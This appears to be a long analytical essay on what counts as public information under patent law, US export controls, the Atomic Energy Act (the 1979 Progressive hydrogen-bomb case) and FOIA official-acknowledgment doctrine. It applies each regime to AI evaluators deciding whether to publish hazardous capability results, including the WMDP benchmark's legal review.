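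Reyna gave the best reply in a footnote to *Weber*, where Provisur had argued that the slicer's high cost put its manual out of reach. He wrote that cost alone cannot decide the issue because the test concerns the interested public, which for industrial slicers includes companies that can afford them. This fits the purpose of the rule, since a patent restricts people who make, sell or use the invention. The 586 Sourcefire customers already had a description of the invention, and Centripetal's patent, had it stood, could have taken from them a freedom they had paid for. For this purpose, it matters little that a passer-by could not afford the manual.

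The reply is less convincing if it defines the interested public as whoever could pay, because then no price could be too high. A self-employed security engineer may have the skill and the interest but not the money, and she belongs to the interested public on any ordinary reading. Under *Weber*, a cost that is not decisive alone may still count alongside other restrictions, so her inability to pay could matter, but none of these courts explained how much.

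### A dataset behind terms of use

Suppose an evaluator puts a dataset of test questions on a website that AI researchers already use. The title and description are open to everyone. Anyone who creates an account and ticks a box accepting the terms of use can download the questions. The terms allow research use only and prohibit reposting.

This dataset would probably count as public under patent law. A researcher exercising reasonable diligence would find it by subject and tick the box, much as a video engineer might have joined the mailing list in *Infobridge*. The limit to research use resembles the non-commercial condition in *Centripetal*, and the ban on reposting is close to the copyright notice in *Weber*. If the evaluator instead checked each applicant and required a promise of secrecy, the dataset would be more like the reports in the Mitre library. A promise of secrecy that anyone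 in the world can make by ticking a box falls between these cases, and none of the decisions settles whether it would make the dataset non-public. Under US export controls, by contrast, a document that carries limits on further dissemination generally does not count as published.

The dataset would count as public both on the day of release, before anyone had downloaded it, and a year later, after 50,000 people had. Whether those people were university researchers or fraudsters would not matter, because the test depends only on what a skilled and interested person could have done.

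An evaluator who wants to reprint the dataset's questions in a report also needs to know who would newly gain access to them. Terms of use deter only some people. A company's lawyers may refuse the research-only condition, leaving a defender without the data, while someone planning a crime accepts the condition and ignores it. Another would-be misuser may stay away to avoid leaving an account name, and a third may never have heard of the dataset. The report would give these last two the questions without requiring an account or acceptance of the terms. If, hypothetically, 300 people had downloaded the dataset and the report had 40,000 readers, most of those readers would be seeing the questions for the first time, even though the questions would already have counted as public under patent law.

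The download log would be better evidence than the legal answer. It shows how many accounts have obtained the questions and perhaps their institutions, but not who gave a false name or passed on a copy.

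## Published information under US export controls

US export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical information to foreign countries and foreign nationals, mainly to stop military rivals and weapons programmes from obtaining them. An American engineer may therefore need a government licence before emailing technical drawings to a colleague in another country. Showing controlled information to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export, so the rules affect research groups that never send anything abroad.

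Two agencies run most US export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use items. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, other military items, and their technical data.

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the Commerce rules cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, with some exclusions. These include published information, the results of fundamental research, the content of university catalogue courses, and patents. The remaining items are "subject to the EAR", which means only that BIS has jurisdiction over them, and many need no licence. Information also falls outside the rules if it is not "technology", which is roughly the know-how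 needed to develop, produce or use something. A statement that a model scored 60 per cent on a test probably isn't technology in this sense, but a working protocol in the model's transcript might be.

One practical reason to exclude published information from export controls is that a licence requirement achieves little once a foreign buyer can get the same document from a bookshop. The constitutional protection of free speech also limits how far the US government can restrict publishing.

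### Five ways to publish

The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines "published" in *§ 734.7 Published*. Unclassified technology or software is published when it has been made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section introduces its five examples with "such as", so there may be other ways to publish.

An open subscription counts as published if any individual who wants the information can buy it. The current text sets no maximum price. An older edition, Code of Federal Regulations (2011), includes a question from a company that sold technical databases by mail order to anyone, at prices aimed at specialists. The official answer was that the company could sell to foreign customers without a licence, on certain conditions. A service that sells only to vetted institutions does not fit the current example, because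 it is not open to "any individual".

Information in a library counts as published if the library is open to the public and people can obtain documents from it. The rule does not mention catalogues. The Reed College theses would probably count as published despite their poor index, since anyone could ask to see them.

Unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar or trade show counts as publication if the event is generally accessible to the interested public. A workshop that anyone can attend for a fee seems to qualify, but an invitation-only briefing does not.

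Posting on a website counts if the site is available to the public. The regulations do not require that people be able to find the document by subject, so the San Diego computer science report would probably have been published on the day it went online. An unlisted page whose address only ten people know is a harder case, because anyone with the address could open it, but "unlimited distribution" is an odd description of such a page.

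A manuscript counts as published once its author sends it to co-authors, journal editors or reviewers, even if only three people have read it, provided the author intends the information to become publicly available if the journal accepts it. The same rule covers datasets and algorithms, and submissions to the organisers of open conferences or to researchers doing fundamental research. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* similarly says that fundamental research includes research intended for publication, even if no journal ever accepts it.

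Without a manuscript rule, an American scientist might need a licence to submit a paper to a foreign journal. Dutch officials required virologists to get a licence before sending an influenza paper to an American journal. But the American rule depends on what the author intends to make public. If an evaluator sends foreign reviewers a full report but plans to cut the elicitation setup from the public version, the rule would seem to cover everything except that setup.

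### Limits on passing a document on

The Commerce definition differs most clearly from patent law in the words "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." A patent court asks whether interested people could get the document. The Commerce definition also requires that they be free to pass it on.

A dataset of test questions whose terms of use forbid reposting is probably a printed publication under patent law, but it probably would not count as published under export controls, because everyone who obtains it has agreed to those terms. The difference makes some sense if export officials care about where information can still spread. Keeping the promise not to repost limits that spread, but it does not help an inventor seeking to patent an idea that is already in the dataset.

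Not every restrictive notice prevents information from counting as published. *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), a State Department proposal to use the same wording in the arms regulations, explains that the relevant restrictions do not include copyright. This is sensible, since otherwise almost no book would count as published. A manual with an ordinary copyright notice might therefore count as published, while one sold under a confidentiality agreement would not. A ban on reposting in a website's terms of use could be read either way, although a contractual promise looks more like a confidentiality agreement.

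Unindexed documents are therefore more likely to count as published under export rules than under patent law, and restricted documents are less likely to. A report that an evaluator puts on an obscure public web page could count as published for export purposes but not for patents. If the evaluator added a title, a subject index and a ban on sharing, the report could count as published for patents but not for export purposes.

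### When withholding brings controls back

Research can also fall outside the Commerce rules before it is published. The exclusion for fundamental research, in section 734.8 of the same regulations, covers research in science, engineering and mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. The researchers must intend to publish the results and must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

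A sponsor may review a draft before publication solely to make sure it does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied, and a short delay to protect patent rights is also acceptable. If an AI developer can veto an outside evaluator's findings for any reason, the evaluator has probably lost the exclusion, at least until the developer lifts the restriction. Researchers who voluntarily submit a draft to the US government keep the exclusion if they release the work in line with the review. The section has no similar provision for a safety review by a private group or a foreign government.

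Withholding a result can make it subject to export controls. BIS states in a note that once researchers decide to keep technology from their results restricted or proprietary, it becomes subject to the EAR if it is otherwise within the scope of the rules. Suppose an American evaluator publishes a headline finding, withholds the elicitation code as too dangerous, and wants to send the code to a government AI institute abroad. If the code is controlled technology, that transfer may need a licence, whereas posting the code publicly would not, because the code would then meet the definition of "published".

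Under US export controls, sharing dangerous results with one trusted reader carries a legal risk that publishing them removes, which is close to the opposite of what an evaluator worried about misuse would want. An article in Lawfare describes a related problem in biological evaluations. Evaluators can limit the work to US citizens and get worse evaluations, or they can include foreign experts and risk civil and criminal penalties. Publishing the material might reduce the legal risk, but then dangerous biology would no longer stay among experts.

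### Why the test cannot guide the decision

Suppose an evaluator has written software that she would need a licence to email to a colleague in Brazil. If she first posts it on an open website with no conditions, it counts as published under the Commerce definition, and she can then email the same software freely. The definition does not require her to ask anyone before posting it.

Software that was not public on Monday may be public by Wednesday only because its developer decided to publish it. She can use the rule to work out the legal consequences of publishing, but not as a reason to publish, because her own decision determines whether the software is public.

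The exclusion applies equally to trivial and very dangerous unclassified technology, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular result is safe to release. It may well reflect a judgment about harm for the system as a whole. Officials knew that some unclassified technology is dangerous and still chose not to require permission before publication, perhaps because they thought openness was worth the risk.

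The circularity disappears when someone else has already published the same information. An evaluator who wants to repeat two paragraphs from an open journal can verify that they are published and rely on that for export purposes, though she still has to weigh the attention hazard of repeating them. The exclusion also applies only to the information itself and does not cover everything a person does with it. BIS separately regulates certain activities by Americans that relate to the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and missiles.

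### Permission first under the arms regulations

The State Department's equivalent of "published" is "public domain", which here does not mean that copyright has expired. CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*, a copy of the regulation from February 2026, defines it as published information that is generally accessible or available to the public through one of eight routes, including newsstands and second-class mail. The State and Commerce rules differ mainly in how they treat websites, manuscripts and research.

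| Form of release | Commerce: "published" | State: "public domain" |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Open to any individual | Open to any individual |
| Library | Open to the public, which can obtain documents | Open to the public, or the public can obtain documents |
| Conference | Unlimited distribution; event generally accessible to the interested public | Unlimited distribution; event generally accessible to the public and in the United States |
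| Website | Any site available to the public | No separate route; "public release" in any form needs agency approval |
| Submitted manuscript | Counts if the author intends publication | No separate route |
| Fundamental research | Separate exclusion, not limited to universities | Only at accredited US institutions of higher learning |

An evaluator at a company or non-profit institute therefore cannot use the route for university research. If a result contains technical data about a military item, the evaluator cannot safely assume that posting it online puts it in the public domain, because the route for public release in any form requires approval from the responsible US government agency.

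In June 2015 the State Department proposed a rule stating explicitly that anyone who wanted to make technical data public by any means, including in a book, at a trade show or on the internet, would first need authorisation. This could come from the department, the Defense Department's security review office, or another official with the authority to give it. Passing on data that someone else had released without authorisation would also be a violation, but only for a person who knew the release was unauthorised. The government could give a person that knowledge by sending them a notice.

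The department insisted that the authorisation requirement was "not new" and that the proposal merely made it explicit. This was a strong claim, since the existing text mentioned approval in only one of its routes. In 2016, the State Department amended its definitions of "export", "release" and some related terms, according to BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. But the definition of public domain still lists eight routes and keeps the approval condition for public release. The proposed authorisation paragraph is not in the current regulation, and the place where it would have gone is marked "reserved". Its absence doesn't show that officials changed their minds about what the law already required.

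Requiring approval partly avoids the circularity of the Commerce rules, because authors can't use that route to put their own data in the public domain. But an agency official must then judge whether release would do more harm than good, and the definition of "public domain" contains no guidance on how to decide.

### Software that stays controlled after posting

Section 734.7 has two exceptions, for encryption software and for files used to make guns. Posting either one on the internet does not necessarily end Commerce's control over it.

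Published encryption software in a listed category remains subject to the EAR, except for some *object code*, the form of a program that a computer can run directly. The exception applies only if the corresponding *source code*, the form that programmers write and read, meets further conditions. A printed book that sets out encryption source code is not itself subject to the EAR, but the same source code on a disc is. With some effort, anyone with a scanner could convert the printed code to electronic form, so the distinction can only delay a determined reader.

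The firearm exception covers files posted online for producing certain firearms, or their frames and receivers, when the files are ready to go into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment. A written account of how gunsmiths make the same part can still be published in the ordinary way. BIS added the exception in January 2020, after years of litigation over whether Defense Distributed, a Texas group, could post files for 3D-printed guns.

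Both exceptions suggest that whether information is directly usable can matter more than whether it is already public. A machinist may learn little from a gun file that she could not work out from a drawing, but someone with a 3D printer and no machining skill gains a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argued that, in AI, using code takes less skill than using a scientific insight. An evaluator who publishes a script for running an elicitation method could add risk even if a paper described the method a year earlier.

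Most software leaves the Commerce Department's control as soon as someone publishes it. The exceptions for encryption software and gun files are narrow and have their own political histories. An elicitation script that fell under neither exception would be treated like any other published software, however much easier it made the task.

### The short history of a control on model weights

For a while the United States had an export control specifically on AI models. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which it described as adding a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning models whose developers have not made the weights widely available. The new entry on the Commerce list, 4E091, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

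The rule left out open-weight models, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in its summary. It also left out closed models that were less powerful than the most advanced open one, even if they exceeded the computing threshold. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could use a licence exception to export controlled weights, except to countries under an arms embargo.

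The exclusion of open weights is an extreme case of the same circularity. A developer could not freely send its best closed model to a buyer in a restricted country, but it could remove the model from control by publishing the weights for everyone, including that buyer.

The exclusion of weaker closed models compared each model with what the public already had. This is close to the idea of marginal risk, since a foreign buyer gains little from stealing or importing a model if a better one is free to download. But each time a developer released a stronger open model, more closed models would have become exempt from control, without anyone deciding that their capabilities had become safe. Williams and colleagues' worry about accepting small increases in risk applies here too. The exclusion also compared models as a whole, so a closed model that was weaker overall but unusually good at one dangerous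 task might have escaped control.

The rule's main compliance date was 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. This did not legally end the rule, though some people thought it had. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, records that one version of the press release described the rescission as "announced" and another as "initiated". The department told the auditors that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The control on closed weights was therefore still in the regulations as late as May 2026, but officials were under instructions not to enforce it.

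BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule and stated that it had "never been enforced". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the change took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed entry 4E091, together with a related provision for foreign-made products. The new restrictions concern advanced chips and remote access to data centres that use them. The United States therefore no longer has a dedicated export control on model weights, and the exclusion for open weights was never tested in practice.

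A control on model weights would not have covered everything a model can output. An article in Just Security argues that today's leading models can probably generate technical information that falls under both the Commerce rules and the arms regulations, and that a foreign user may be able to get it through an ordinary web interface. If a transcript in a capability report contains controlled dual-use technology, releasing the report openly would make that technology published under the Commerce rules. If the transcript contains technical data about a weapon, posting it without approval could break the arms regulations, even if the model assembled the answer entirely from public sources.

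### How one benchmark handled the rules

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the best-known public test of hazardous knowledge in language models, went through a legal check of this kind. It contains about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which researchers use to measure what a model knows and to test methods for making it forget. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material but, as far as the team could ensure, do not include the material itself.

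Subject experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it immediately. Two more experts then checked each question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns lay. Finally, outside lawyers helped assess whether publication would comply with the Commerce and State regulations. The Center for AI Safety, which led the project, also reports on its web page *The WMDP Benchmark* that the team followed export control law with advice from counsel.

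This is the team's own account, and it omits the lawyers' reasoning and the number of questions they rejected, if any. It is still useful evidence of how careful researchers approached the problem. The legal review was worth doing even though the questions were going onto an open website, because posting something online does not by itself put it in the public domain under the arms regulations.

In a separate expert review, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that they judged to contain sensitive information, and kept them as a private test set. They defended publishing some of the other material by arguing that a low-skilled person could readily find it through routine online sources, and they thought open disclosure was unlikely to add significant risk. This version of the "already public" argument considers who could already find the information and what they would gain from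 the benchmark. The export rules would not have required the team to consider either point for a question that was lawful to publish.

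## The Progressive case: weapons reports on open library shelves

American export rules generally let people publish unclassified technology, but under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret until the government decides otherwise, no matter who produced it. In 1979 the government used the act to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the author said all his information came from unclassified sources.

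### Information that is secret from its creation

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill had a section called "Dissemination of Information" that favoured the free exchange of basic science. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), senators wanted tighter control after news of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. They renamed the section "Control of Information" and created a category called *Restricted Data*.

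Restricted Data means all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, or the use of these materials to generate energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. The term does not refer to documents behind fees or logins. Because the definition depends on subject matter alone, a new idea about weapon design is secret as soon as someone has it. Officials call such information "born classified".

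The definition does not mention public accessibility. Read literally, it covers a sentence in a foreign encyclopedia if the American government has never declassified the information. Three days before the main hearing in the magazine's case, the press lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that on this theory the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the article's information.

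It was less clear whether Congress meant the category to include the work of private citizens. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, that the category probably did include such work, but that an amendment could remove any doubt. Congress never passed one. In the 1960s, when companies began research on enriching uranium, the Commission drafted rules for privately produced secrets but never issued them, because lawyers kept questioning whether the act and the Constitution allowed them. Private citizens could legally possess Restricted Data and had no duty to submit their writing for review.

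Officials considered what was already public when deciding what to declassify. J. G. Beckerly, the Commission's director of classification, told Congress in 1953 that withholding American data on nuclear reactors was "pointless" once other nations had published similar data. This is an early version of the argument from marginal risk, though Beckerly let the Commission decide when the argument applied.

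### The article and the lawsuit

*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, had commissioned the article from Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Its editors wanted to show that official secrecy about nuclear weapons was ineffective and kept citizens out of an important debate. On 27 February 1979 they sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials there to check its technical accuracy. The officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that portion so the magazine could publish the rest. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

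The act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the government ask a court to prevent a disclosure. The definition of Restricted Data has no exception for public information, but the "reason to believe" requirement still let the magazine argue that the information was already public. Someone who repeats well-known facts has little reason to believe that doing so will help a foreign power. The constitutional protection of free speech also creates a heavy presumption against *prior restraint*, a court order that blocks publication in advance.

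The government's most ambitious argument, as summarised by Warren (1979) in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, was that it could censor information already in the public domain if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the country. The government also claimed that the article had a core of previously unpublished information. In its view, the court should compare the article's practical effect with that of earlier disclosures, so the earlier publication of a particular fact was not decisive.

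The magazine replied that its data were in the public domain and available to "any diligent seeker", and that other nations already had them or could get them. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, it relied partly on *United States v. Heine* (1945), an espionage case, to show that public information could not justify prosecution or suppression. Heine had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany from magazines, trade catalogues, letters to manufacturers and conversations at the New York World's Fair. His reports were themselves a synthesis, so the case was directly relevant to the government's argument.

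### The ruling in March

Warren, the district judge, granted the injunction on 26 March. He concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He accepted that some of the other information had appeared in "scattered public sources". He wrote that these suggested several possible designs, but none correctly described the type used in American weapons. The physicist Hans Bethe had given the same opinion in a sworn statement for the government.

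The House committee later read the opinion as resting on how Morland compiled and analysed the information, not on the individual pieces. This probably overstates the role of compilation. Warren's main finding was that part of the article was new, and he introduced his point about compilation with the words "Even if some of the information is in the public domain". He wrote that an author needs expertise to recognise which facts are relevant and to ask the right questions. His example was G. I. Taylor, a physicist who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which few of the magazine's readers could have done.

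Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and develop the bomb sooner. He mentioned a basic oversight by French physicists in the late 1930s that other nuclear physicists failed to notice for about a year.

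He also observed that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb twenty-six years after the first American test, which he took as a sign that the information was not easy to get. This is weak evidence because, by his own account, a country also needs factories and scientists. The small number of countries with the bomb may have had little to do with what people could find in libraries.

A "disparity of risk" seems to have decided the matter for Warren. A later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly stopped the article, but wrongly allowing it might result in nuclear war. Publication cannot be undone, which is a good reason for caution. However, Warren never estimated how likely the article was to contribute to a war, and without some estimate the same reasoning would justify stopping any publication with an imaginable path to catastrophe. He also saw no plausible reason why the public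 needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered the parties mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested settling out of court and warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The parties did not accept by the deadline of two o'clock that afternoon.

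### Two reports in a public library

The magazine soon had better evidence. Officials had mistakenly declassified two laboratory reports in full, and both had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos Scientific Library. The magazine said they had been there for several years. The government removed them as soon as it discovered the error. Both sides agreed that one report revealed, in the context of weapons, all three concepts that the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

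This was a problem for the injunction, because in March Warren had relied on his finding that one of the three had never appeared in the public literature. The magazine asked him to lift the order. He refused in June in a second opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), holding that the mistake had not put the reports in "the public domain".

He relied first on *Knopf v. Colby* (1975), in which an appeals court held that classified information is not in the public domain unless it has been officially disclosed. The court reasoned that readers know a reporter's guess may be wrong but believe an official who is in a position to know. Later courts developed this idea into a stricter test for official disclosure. The court's reasoning does not fit the library reports well, because they were the government's own documents. The government had told Warren that they were the only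 two authoritative publications on the subject, so a physicist who came across them would have had no reason to treat them as rumour.

A better argument for the government is that disclosure should require a decision by someone with the authority to make it. Eric Fygi, a lawyer at the Department of Energy, distinguished such decisions from clerical errors in a 1980 letter to the House Committee on Government Operations. He doubted that the department could make information secret again once an assistant secretary had properly declassified it, because the decision changes the status of thousands of documents and the information soon spreads. He did not extend this doubt to information released by clerical error. The distinction protects the government from losing a secret through a clerk's mistake, but it doesn't help a library reader, who can't tell whether the clerk was right to shelve the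 report.

Warren also cited two decisions for the principle that an earlier release should not bind the government if further release would endanger national security. The government had taken this principle from freedom-of-information law, where the question is whether an agency must hand over its records. An agency that has released a file by accident can reasonably refuse to release it again. Forbidding a private writer to describe its contents is a much bigger step, because the writer is not asking the agency for anything.

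Warren's most practical point was that nobody knew who had read the reports. He examined sworn statements about access to them and could not tell whether foreign scientists or intelligence agents had obtained the information, so he saw no proof that the injunction had become useless. If very few people had seen the reports, taking them off the shelves and stopping the article could still have kept their contents from most foreign weapons programmes. But the heavy presumption against prior restraint is supposed to put the burden of justifying it on the government, and Warren resolved the uncertainty against the magazine.

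Under patent law, the reports could have counted as printed publications if the library had catalogued them by subject, and removing them later would not have changed that. Warren was concerned only with people who might build a hydrogen bomb, so he cared more about who had actually read the reports, but he had no good evidence of this.

The magazine also submitted newspaper and magazine articles and an encyclopedia entry that it said revealed some or all of the three concepts. Warren dismissed them as speculative and general. He wrote that there was a "marked difference" between specifying the three concepts and mentioning many others that might or might not matter.

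### How the case ended

By then the dispute was prompting people to publish more. In April four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory had written to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government was releasing classified information through the lawsuit. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia article from Middle Tennessee State University, their letter also identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. The department did not declassify it until March 1980, so it remained officially secret for months after it had appeared in print.

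On 27 August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent a letter about hydrogen bomb design to three members of Congress and several newspapers. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the letter contained substantially the same Restricted Data as Morland's article. On 15 September the government obtained an order to stop a student-oriented newspaper in Berkeley from printing it. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper that was not one of the letter's known recipients, published it. On 17 September the government announced that it would stop trying to suppress the information.

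The appeals court had heard the magazine's appeal on 13 September but never ruled on the arguments. MTSU reports that the court "vacated" the injunction, but the 1 October entry in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) is the single word "dismissed". The Progressive ran Morland's article as its cover story that November. In a settlement hearing the following year, Warren said the government would not prosecute anyone, and he left the magazine to pay legal costs of about $250,000.

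No appellate court therefore decided whether the government can censor a combination of public facts, or whether an accidental declassification makes a document public. The House committee called the value of Warren's decision as a precedent "unclear". The Department of Energy nevertheless told the committee that the act had worked, because courts had enforced it until a third party published. Congressman Paul McCloskey disagreed, since in the end the law "didn't suppress the information". The lawsuit kept Morland's article out of print for more than six months, a delay that would have been useful if Warren was right that time was important.

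But foreign weapons scientists could also tell from the lawsuit that the article was worth reading. The committee's report describes an earlier case in which secrecy itself revealed information. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that American and British journals no longer contained papers on nuclear fission, and that the leading physicists' names had disappeared from print. He concluded that the Americans had made the work secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

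### When a synthesis adds something

The *aggregation argument* is the claim that a collection of public facts can be dangerous even if none of them is dangerous alone. This must sometimes be true. Suppose a technical problem involves six choices and textbooks describe four options for each. All twenty-four options are public, but there are 4,096 (4⁶) ways to choose one option for each. If only one combination works, an article that identifies it contains information that the textbooks do not. Warren probably had something like this in mind when he distinguished specifying the right concepts from merely mentioning many possible ones.

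An article that only lists the twenty-four options in one place is different. It saves the reader some time in the library, which may help someone impatient, but it does not help anyone choose between the options. So it matters whether a synthesis picks out what works or only collects what others have written. In *Lesar v. Department of Justice* (1978), a case the government cited, a researcher argued that names deleted from the files on Martin Luther King's assassination were public because he could work out many of them. His conclusions depended on his own knowledge as well as his sources, and the court disagreed with him, reasoning that an expert's ability to piece together an identification does not put it in the public domain.

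Identifying the right combination is useful only if readers have reason to believe it. Morland was a freelance writer, and a foreign weapons scientist might have dismissed his article as another guess. The magazine had asked the government to check the article's accuracy, and during the lawsuit the government released sworn statements that made the article much harder to dismiss. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, swore that its description of the basic principles was correct in general. An expert consultant swore that it went far beyond any other publication in identifying the American design. The House Committee on Government Operations considered the release of these statements a serious breach of security. It also wondered why the government had abandoned its usual policy of neither confirming nor denying such articles.

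The magazine's strongest reply to the aggregation argument is that any government able to build a hydrogen bomb can surely pay people to read the same sources as a freelance writer. Warren himself emphasised that only a government with factories and weapons scientists can build one. Suppressing the synthesis would then mainly affect readers who could never have used it. Hansen also worked outside the weapons programme, but his letter gives this reply only limited support. He wrote it after months of publicity and official statements about the article, so it does not show how easily he could have worked out the design without them.

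The government's best answer is that skilled people often miss things. A team may have every relevant paper and still spend a year on a wrong idea, as the French physicists' colleagues did. One correct article could end the delay. Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" includes teams of this kind. A few countries were plausibly in that position in 1979, though neither of Warren's opinions identifies one.

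The aggregation argument also threatens ordinary scholarship. Anyone who writes a good review article selects reliable sources, discards errors and connects findings that their authors never connected. Warren found Morland's article dangerous because it was "comprehensive, accurate and detailed", qualities that a good review also has. If those qualities were enough to justify suppression, officials could suppress the best review of a dangerous subject while leaving a careless one alone.

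The government could answer that its argument covered only syntheses that threaten immediate, direct and irreparable harm, and that the act covers only nuclear information. Hardly any review articles would meet both conditions. But within a dangerous field, the protection for authors depends on how strictly judges apply the harm condition. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Brennan wanted proof in that case that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a disaster, a standard that would protect almost every review. Judge Warren stopped Morland's article because it "could possibly" help a country move faster, and many good reviews of hazardous science could do that.

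A fair way to apply the aggregation argument would be to compare what competent readers can do with the synthesis to what they can do in the same time with only its sources. Warren had only the experts' conflicting opinions. He considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him on the danger, but decided it would just add more opinions. He would have learned more from seeing how far physicists who had never worked on weapons could get with the public sources.

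## Leaked information and official confirmation

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information about defence or foreign policy. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as intelligence sources and methods.

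In national security cases, American courts usually let an agency withhold information even after a newspaper has printed it or a former official has described it, rejecting requesters' argument that withholding it no longer achieves anything. The exception is *official acknowledgment*, a documented disclosure by the responsible agency itself. Judge Warren relied on an early version of this rule when he held that the two accidentally declassified weapons reports were not in the public domain.

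### Three conditions

Judge Henderson (2007), in *Paul Wolf v. Central Intelligence Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation*, listed what a requester must show to prove official acknowledgment:

1. The information requested is as specific as the information released earlier.
2. It matches the information released earlier.
3. It has already become public through "an official and documented disclosure".

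The first two conditions prevent a requester from using a limited disclosure to obtain records that go well beyond it. Evidence given to Congress about a CIA station in the 1960s did not oblige the agency to release records about the same station in the 1950s. In another case, the CIA had declassified general descriptions of its interrogation methods, but it could still withhold detailed accounts of how it had captured and questioned particular people.

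The third condition excludes leaks. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Waiver and Prior Disclosure*, a guide for requesters, explains that statements by journalists, unidentified agency staff, other agencies and even Congress do not count as official disclosure. In one case, the CIA sent a former employee a letter containing classified information and forgot to mark it classified. A congressman printed the letter in the *Congressional Record* with the former employee's permission. A court accepted that the letter was now public record, but held that the CIA had not officially disclosed its contents.

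Courts give two reasons for this strictness. The first is that confirmation by someone in a position to know removes doubt. Suppose a foreign intelligence service reads in a newspaper that a certain engineer works for the CIA, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that this is true. If the CIA confirms it, the service can be almost certain. An appeals court said in 1983 that official acknowledgment of a widely discussed fact "might well be new information".

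The second reason is diplomatic. A foreign government may believe a leak about its cooperation with the CIA and still choose to ignore it, but an official statement may force it to retaliate. The statement then does harm by ending a convenient pretence, even though it tells nobody anything new.

### Gaitán and Valfells

The requester in *Wolf* was a historian interested in Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician whose assassination in April 1948 set off riots in Bogotá. In 2000 the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any records about him. Lawyers call this a *Glomar response*, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship that was the subject of an earlier request. A CIA official swore that revealing even the existence of a file could show foreign services whom the agency was interested in, frighten off future sources and annoy friendly governments.

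Henderson accepted all this, but the CIA had already made some of its information about Gaitán public. Days after the assassination, Congress held a hearing on whether the agency had failed to foresee the riots. The CIA's director, Admiral Hillenkoetter, wanted to show that it had foreseen them, so he read aloud from dispatches that mentioned Gaitán. The trial judge thought he had only read a prepared statement, but the appeals court reviewed the transcript and disagreed. The CIA could therefore no longer refuse to say whether those dispatches existed.

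The victory was narrow because the testimony confirmed the existence of the dispatches Hillenkoetter had quoted, but not of any other records about Gaitán. The trial court still had to consider the contents of the dispatches as a separate matter.

In *Thomas E. Moore, III v. Central Intelligence Agency* (Henderson, 2011), the disclosure came from the FBI, so it did not count as official confirmation by the CIA. Moore wanted records about Sveinn Valfells, an Icelandic textile merchant with alleged communist ties. The FBI had given him a censored copy of its 1956 report on Valfells, which stated that its body contained information from the CIA. The CIA had confirmed in court that it asked the FBI to remove some "CIA-originated information", but it gave a Glomar response about Valfells, refusing to confirm or deny that it had records on him.

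The court ruled for the CIA. The FBI could not make an acknowledgment on the CIA's behalf, and the CIA's own statement was too vague because Moore could not prove that the deleted passages were about Valfells. This reasoning seems rather artificial, since a report titled with Valfells's name said that it contained CIA information, and few readers would have doubted that some of that information concerned him. The ruling makes more sense as a rule about who may disclose a secret than as an estimate of what the public knew.

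### The Perroots memo

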